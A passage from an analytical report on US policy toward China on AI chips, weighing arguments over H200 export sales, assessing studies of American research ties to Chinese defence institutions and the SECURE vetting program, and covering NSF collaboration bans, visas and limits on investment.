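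Other estimates put the gap per chip at a similar size or larger. Pottinger cited Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the ratio to reach seventeen by 2027. That forecast relies on Huawei's published plans. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* notes that McGuire worked on technology and national security on the Biden NSC. Chhabra worked in the same field there. McGuire is independent of the chip companies but hardly neutral, since he favours keeping the controls.

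A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing called the H200 six times better than the best chip "available to China", and about nine times above the limit in the export rules. This comparison and Chhabra's may measure different things, because a chip "available to China" could be one that Nvidia was allowed to sell there. That could explain why the two figures seem to conflict, given that the H200 is not America's best chip. If the sixfold figure is right, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would equal 3.6 million of the best chips available to China at the time of the briefing.

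### The case for selling

The White House has had commercial and diplomatic reasons to allow sales. The tariff gives the government a share of the proceeds, and the licences came out of negotiations with Beijing. When Trump was asked in November 2026 about a delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, he suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said relations were very good, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). On this view, chips are one part of a larger bargain. Chhabra objected to that bargain in particular, arguing that America would hand over its best technology in return for licences to buy minerals and magnets, which China would grant only until it no longer needed the technology.

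Huang made the fullest case for selling, starting with lost sales. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent since Joe Biden took office (Fortune, 2025). By October he put it at zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). American chip companies pay for research out of revenue, so if they lose a large market, they could eventually lose their lead.

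Huang also argued that controls speed up Chinese competition. If Chinese researchers cannot get enough Nvidia chips, he said, "they will use their own". By 2026, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*, he was saying that Huawei had had a record year and was selling its technology abroad. Tiffert had warned of the same effect in 2023. In August 2026, James wrote that Chinese-made chips had already cornered the market by the time the H200 arrived.

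Huang said that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and he concluded in The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* that American technology must be sold there to become the global standard. Chhabra also wanted the world to run on American technology, but he meant American models running on American chips in American data centres. On that view, chips sold to Alibaba would help rival models spread. Each position suits the man's employer, since Huang's Nvidia sells chips and Chhabra's Anthropic sells models.

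The events of 2026 have weakened the case for selling. Washington allowed sales of the H200 and Beijing kept most of the chips out, which suggests that China's drive for self-sufficiency no longer depends on what America bans, if it ever did. Earlier American bans may well have taught Beijing not to rely on Nvidia, but lifting them has not restored that reliance. Huang's claim that China has all the chips it needs is also hard to reconcile with his admission to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. And if the claim were true, new sales would do little to keep China using American technology.

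Beijing's refusal is also awkward for the view that a shortage of compute is the one thing holding China back. If that were true, the government would be giving up a great deal by leaving 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Either Beijing thinks the shortage is bearable or it cares more about building up its own industry.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese companies. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the NSC and is now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, supports them. He testified to the Senate in June 2026 that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other firms had publicly named access to advanced chips as their major constraint (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). This matches what Pottinger heard from the conference in January.

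The controls' effect on Chinese AI models is harder to see. Chhabra said the controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese development, but that Chinese labs were staying "right on our heels". He attributed this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. If distillation works that well, withholding chips will not keep Chinese models far behind unless American companies can also stop the copying. DeepSeek's R1 is not clear evidence of the controls' effect, because the company trained it on H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed.

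Chhabra asked senators to consider where the competition would stand without the controls. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The evidence suggests only that Chinese companies have less computing power than they would like and have so far done well with what they have.

### What the program's co-chairs have said

Tiffert spoke at a House Oversight roundtable on economic competition with China on 14 July 2026. The official title mentioned "the AI Race", but the chairman's opening remarks in the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Leads Roundtable on Strategic Competition with China* (2026) dealt mainly with tax law, energy and Chinese control of key industries, and did not mention export controls. The Hoover Institution's one-sentence notice of Tiffert's appearance does not give his view on chip sales, so his 2023 chapter, which gives a mixed assessment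 of the controls, is still the better guide to his view.

In January 2025, Economy and Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the new administration would need more than targeted tariffs to manage competition with China. They returned to the argument on Economy's podcast, *China Considered*, according to a Hoover Institution briefing. Hart's example there was Lithuania, which faced Chinese trade pressure from August 2021 and replaced almost all of its trade with China. They were discussing how to withstand economic pressure, not whether Nvidia should sell the H200. Neither co-chair can be assumed to share the position that Chhabra and Pottinger took in Congress.

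### How Washington responded

Trump approved the H200 later the same month, against Chhabra's advice. The House Foreign Affairs Committee was more receptive to Pottinger. Citizen Portal's *House Foreign Affairs hearing* (2026), a machine-written summary and so only a rough guide, describes alarm in both parties about the H200 decision. The other two witnesses, Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass and the former Biden official Jon Finer, also warned against the sales, so no witness argued for them. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, asked the Commerce Department for its licensing documents. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, used the hearing to promote his AI Overwatch Act, which he had proposed before Pottinger spoke.

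The version now headed for the defence bill gives Pottinger less than he asked for. It would ban sales of Blackwell chips, which the administration was already refusing to allow, but would let H200 sales continue unless Congress blocked a particular licence. The ban could also lapse after 18 months, but he wanted "durable guardrails". The MATCH Act comes closer to his request that allies "level up", although negotiators softened it. Instead of banning ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, it would require the company to get American permission.

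Policy on remote access has moved in the direction Chhabra wanted, but others were already working on the issue. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill on it in 2025, and the House has passed it. BIS issued its own rule on 16 November 2026, days after Huang resigned. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, which rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. That scandal is a more likely reason for the rule's timing than testimony given almost a year earlier.

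## How should the United States protect research and limit investment in China?

Export controls hardly apply to university science. NSDD-189, a Reagan-era directive, leaves unclassified "fundamental" research largely free of restrictions. An American laboratory can therefore develop computer vision with a Chinese institute that the US government would not allow to buy the best American AI chips. Tiffert, the USCW program's co-chair, has worked on this gap for years. He studies research security, which means protecting research from theft, military diversion and improper influence without ending legitimate collaboration.

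### Two studies of American research partners

Tiffert edited *Global Engagement: Rethinking Risk in the Research Enterprise* in 2020. For its first chapter, he and Jeffrey Stoff, then a Defense Department analyst, surveyed scientific articles in English and Chinese from January 2013 to March 2019. They looked for American partners of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities that belong to China's defence industry. They identified more than 250 collaborations, according to the Hoover Institution's announcement. Some of the Chinese researchers had worked on classified military projects, and others had left defence work off their CVs.

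The invitation to the launch event, the Hoover Institution's *Global Engagement* (2020), went further and stated that such collaborations had "directly contributed" to China's military modernisation. Joint articles are weak evidence for that, because they show that two people worked together and on what, but not that the Chinese side learned something it could not have read in a journal. Since Tiffert and Stoff picked the seven universities for their military ties, the 250 cases do not show how common the problem is in American research with China as a whole. The doctored CVs may be the most useful finding, because they show that an American scientist cannot rely on what a partner discloses.

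The second study, *Eyes Wide Open* (2021), examined one organisation in depth, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA). CASIA is a world leader in AI and brain science, and it also develops surveillance technology for China's police. Tiffert and Stoff reviewed its publications, leadership, partnerships and dozens of spin-off companies, five of them closely. They described the results to Barboza (2022) in *Why the U.S. Needs to Do Its Homework on Chinese Research Partners*. Their data included 224 American research institutions. Almost 40 percent of the articles they examined involved American collaboration in medicine and neuroscience with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). More than 80 percent of the articles that credited the NIH were linked to one CASIA laboratory, which works mainly on computer vision and surveillance.

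Stoff did not dispute the value of the NIH-funded research, but he saw "a real risk" of diversion because some of CASIA's brain scientists also worked on surveillance. Tiffert said that the study documented diversion, but the overlap in staff alone does not prove that any particular American result was used in police cameras. Stoff called CASIA a "poster child", so it is a poor guide to the average Chinese institute. Stoff and Tiffert also withheld the names of the 224 institutions to keep attention on the system, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how serious each case was.

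### What Tiffert asks of a university

Tan Tieniu, CASIA's best-known scientist, shows what the checks would involve. He trained in Britain, helped found the institute and built its reputation partly through foreign partnerships. He also held shares or a leading post in at least four spin-offs that sell mass surveillance products, and police used their products in Xinjiang. He later became a deputy director of Beijing's liaison office in Hong Kong, and the US Treasury sanctioned him. Stoff said that Tan still kept up substantial international research collaboration.

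In 2021, a university that checked only the Entity List would have found no obstacle to an American neuroscientist working with Tan's institute, CASIA, because Tiffert and Stoff were still urging the Commerce Department to add it. Under the review they proposed, which the Hoover Institution summarises, the university would also find out where any personal, biometric or genetic data came from and whether the subjects had consented. It would plan for the possibility that the Chinese state takes the research or data for other purposes, and consider how a police state could use a method that looks harmless. If the scientist cannot answer such questions satisfactorily, Tiffert said, "maybe you shouldn't be working with that partner".

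He set out the wider argument on a November 2024 Hoover Institution panel, *Critical Issues in the US-China Science and Technology Relationship*. He wants to keep the freedom that NSDD-189 protects. But much open research is only a step or two from uses that harm American interests or values, and he said some foreign actors treat it as "a pantry they can raid". If scientists do whatever the law allows with whomever they like, he expects politicians to intervene heavy-handedly, so he asks universities to act first.

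Tiffert thinks it is a mistake to treat every country alike. He gave the example of a paper in the biology journal *Cell* whose authors withheld their data, citing China's data security laws. The journal published it anyway, and he doubted that it would have made the same exception for anyone else.

Tiffert also opposes cutting off research with China. Tiffert and Diamond (2024), in *Understanding Research Security & Integrity Risks Concerning the PRC*, listed non-discrimination among their first principles and showed how much the United States would lose by ending collaboration. China accounted for 26.6 percent of America's joint research with its ten largest partner countries, almost twice Britain's share. Tiffert told Barboza that universities should think like investors in emerging markets and weigh each partner's risk against the potential benefits of the work. Universities would sometimes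 go ahead with precautions, and they would reject a few projects outright, such as one on how swarms of drones could attack aircraft carriers.

Stoff is less sure that checking can work. "There's no safe zone in China," he said, because the Party can redirect research in any critical technology even if the partner has a clean record. Pottinger used nearly the same argument against end-use checks on exports. Tiffert accepts the premise but treats the danger as a matter of degree. That is reasonable for most of science, where a diverted result would do little harm, but harder to defend in the few fields where a single one could matter a great deal. Tiffert's own list of projects that "cross the line" suggests he would agree.

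### The SECURE program

Individual scientists cannot do this detective work alone, and *Global Engagement* recommended a government-sponsored body to help them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has since funded a similar effort, SECURE, a five-year, $67 million program that Congress authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. According to NSF, the University of Washington received $50 million for a centre where universities share information and work out good practice. Texas A&M University received $17 million for SECURE Analytics, which studies the data.

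Tiffert's team at Hoover takes part in both. It is building search tools with Texas A&M and the non-profit Parallax Advanced Research. The tools combine publications, patents, company records and policy documents so that a university can look up a potential partner. Tiffert wants data detailed enough to judge a single laboratory or person. According to the Hoover Institution, its director, Condoleezza Rice, chairs the SECURE Analytics advisory board, whose members include a civil rights attorney.

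The team has also published three primers. One describes how Beijing is reorganising its science system around innovation and security. Another covers China's talent recruitment programs and the limits of American compliance rules in dealing with them. The third is about Iran, which favours defence research and works around sanctions. The Hoover Institution lists all three on its China program page, which also features SECURE Analytics.

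### Does the scrutiny drive scientists away?

The other speakers on the 2024 panel worried mostly about the damage such efforts had already done. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign to prosecute economic espionage and undisclosed Chinese ties. Yasheng Huang, an MIT economist and president of the Asian American Scholar Forum, cited a 2021 survey by his organisation in which more than 70 percent of Chinese American faculty expressed fear about doing science in the United States. Some had stopped applying for federal grants. He also cited research that found the productivity of American life scientists fell by up to 11 percent after the initiative began.

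Huang argued that prosecutors fall back on ethnicity because they do not understand science. He also objected to punishing people for partnerships that universities and the government had encouraged until about 2017. Zhenan Bao, a chemical engineer at Stanford, described unannounced FBI visits to colleagues and students. One grant required her to report visitors from "malign" countries, but nobody had told her what "malign" meant.

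Most of this evidence is about criminal prosecution, which Tiffert does not defend. He said policymakers had panicked and that they "overcorrected and caused harm". But his alternative also has drawbacks. Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who runs an international collaboration of more than 20 nations, complained of "compliance fatigue" and feared that SECURE would add bureaucracy. A tool that rates individual researchers by their links to China could also put the greatest burden on people with family, classmates and former colleagues there, even if it never records ethnicity. Tiffert's team has promised not to stigmatise anyone. It could test that promise by publishing how often its tools flag scholars of Chinese descent whose work turns out to be harmless.

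Tiffert has at least involved the critics. The Hoover Institution's *US Technology, National Security, and Economic Competitiveness* records that on 6 June 2023 Hoover's project on China's Global Sharp Power held an event, *A Fresh Start: Safeguarding People, Rights, and Research Amid US-China Competition*, with Huang's organisation and the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans. Huang agreed that the threat had grown under Xi, who personally heads a commission on combining civilian and military technology. He wanted experts to decide field by field and even laboratory by laboratory, which is close to what Tiffert says SECURE is for.

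Simon and Wagner (2025) think restrictions also leave Americans knowing less about the latest science. They would build on the science agreement that Washington and Beijing renewed in December 2024, which requires reciprocity, closer oversight of data and a binding way to settle disputes.

### Should Congress ban more of it?

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, thinks the wrong universities are running SECURE. In March 2026 the committee published his letter asking NSF to pause the program and review the universities involved (Select Committee on China 2026). He listed papers from 2023 to 2025 that faculty at Washington or Texas A&M wrote with researchers at Chinese defence institutions. One paper had co-authors at the Harbin Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, and was about hyperspectral imaging, which has uses in missile guidance and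 surveillance.

Moolenaar's method resembles that of *Global Engagement* and has the same weakness. He judged the projects by the partner and hardly at all by the subject. He warned that Washington staff might be supporting "operational research" for a Chinese military unit, but the paper in question is about treating blocked heart arteries. Another paper, which he described as ceramic composite research, is about a dental material.

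His list is still evidence against voluntary vetting. Kevin Gamache, the chief research security officer of the Texas A&M system, co-wrote the chapter of *Global Engagement* on how universities should manage foreign risks. Five years later, a Texas A&M researcher published with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology.

NSF then moved towards Moolenaar's position. In 2024 it had introduced a system for weighing the risks of each proposal. Mervis (2026) recalled in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* that NSF's research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, warned at the time against being "fixated on achieving zero risk". On 8 July 2026 the agency gave notice of a flat ban that would stop lead researchers on NSF grants from working with any organisation on the government's restricted lists, or with its employees, for the length of the grant.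 The University of Kentucky told its staff in *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026) that the ban could start as early as 1 October and might cover co-authorship, though NSF had not yet defined "collaboration".

The White House budget office has proposed a broader rule that would extend to every federal agency a 2011 law barring NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China. The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' account of *Washington Post* reporting. The *Post* analysed 50,000 of the comments and found that about 88 percent were negative. A stopgap spending bill delayed the rule from October to December.

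Tiffert accepts a ban for the worst cases, so he disagrees with Moolenaar less than it seems. *Eyes Wide Open* called on federal agencies to refuse to fund projects with partners that support mass surveillance. But on the 2024 panel, he had warned against leaving the decision to funding agencies. He said they know the science but perhaps not the risks, and that much research that is now open could end up "on the wrong side of the fence".

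A ban based on lists can also miss the risks he cares about. *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) relaying a report in *Science*, says Tsinghua University is not on the lists. Tiffert and Diamond had used Tsinghua as their example of the Party's takeover of university leadership. NSF's ban would thus let an American work with Tsinghua on a sensitive subject but not with a listed university on dentistry. Still, everyone can read a list, and Bao told the panel that clear rules cause scientists no trouble. The best use for SECURE's data may be to keep such a list short and accurate.

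### Keeping and attracting scientists

Tiffert argues that protecting research is pointless if the United States does not also pay for it and keep the people who do it. *Silicon Triangle* proposed lifting the annual cap on H-1B skilled-worker visas for graduates in science and engineering. China competes for the same people. In 2023 one of the Seven Sons advertised jobs to Chinese scholars in the United States through a private chat group. The offer, which Tiffert and Diamond reproduced, included a research budget of at least $280,000 a year and a $280,000 housing subsidy.

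Huang himself had turned down Chinese offers because he might not be able to speak freely there. He thought that countries run recruitment programs when they cannot attract people otherwise, and that America's open system was its real advantage. Tiffert answered that the American basketball team could once win the Olympics just by showing up, but now has to train.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Hoover senior fellow Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, traces the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone back. Easier visas might have kept some of the people who returned, though the study cannot show how many wanted to stay. Visas would have made no difference to researchers who never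 applied to leave. One company's researchers are a small sample, but they suggest that the United States can no longer count on training or keeping China's best AI researchers.

### American money in Chinese technology

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The Treasury's rule took effect in January 2025. It forbids some deals and requires investors to report others. In December 2025 Congress wrote the restrictions into statute through the annual defence bill, so a president can no longer end them by revoking an order.

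Chhabra helped shape this policy in the Biden White House, but there is little on record about it from Hoover's other China scholars. None of the eight steps in Pottinger's 2023 chapter concerned American investment in China, and Turpin's remedies for legacy chips were duties and tariffs. Pottinger's argument against selling parts to Chinese toolmakers seems to apply to funding them too, but that is an inference from his views on trade.

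Tiffert has talked more about the shortage of capital at home. Scientists tell him that they cannot find American investors willing to wait while an invention becomes a product, or cannot manufacture it in the United States at a reasonable cost. They go to China, and the technology leaks to competitors there. Huang gave the example of A123, a battery company based on an MIT professor's work. Its American owners failed to expand production, and a Chinese company bought it at the market price and succeeded. Tiffert would change the tax treatment of investment, speed up permits and train more factory workers. Limits on investment in China do none of this, and investors who cannot fund Chinese start-ups will not necessarily fund American ones instead.
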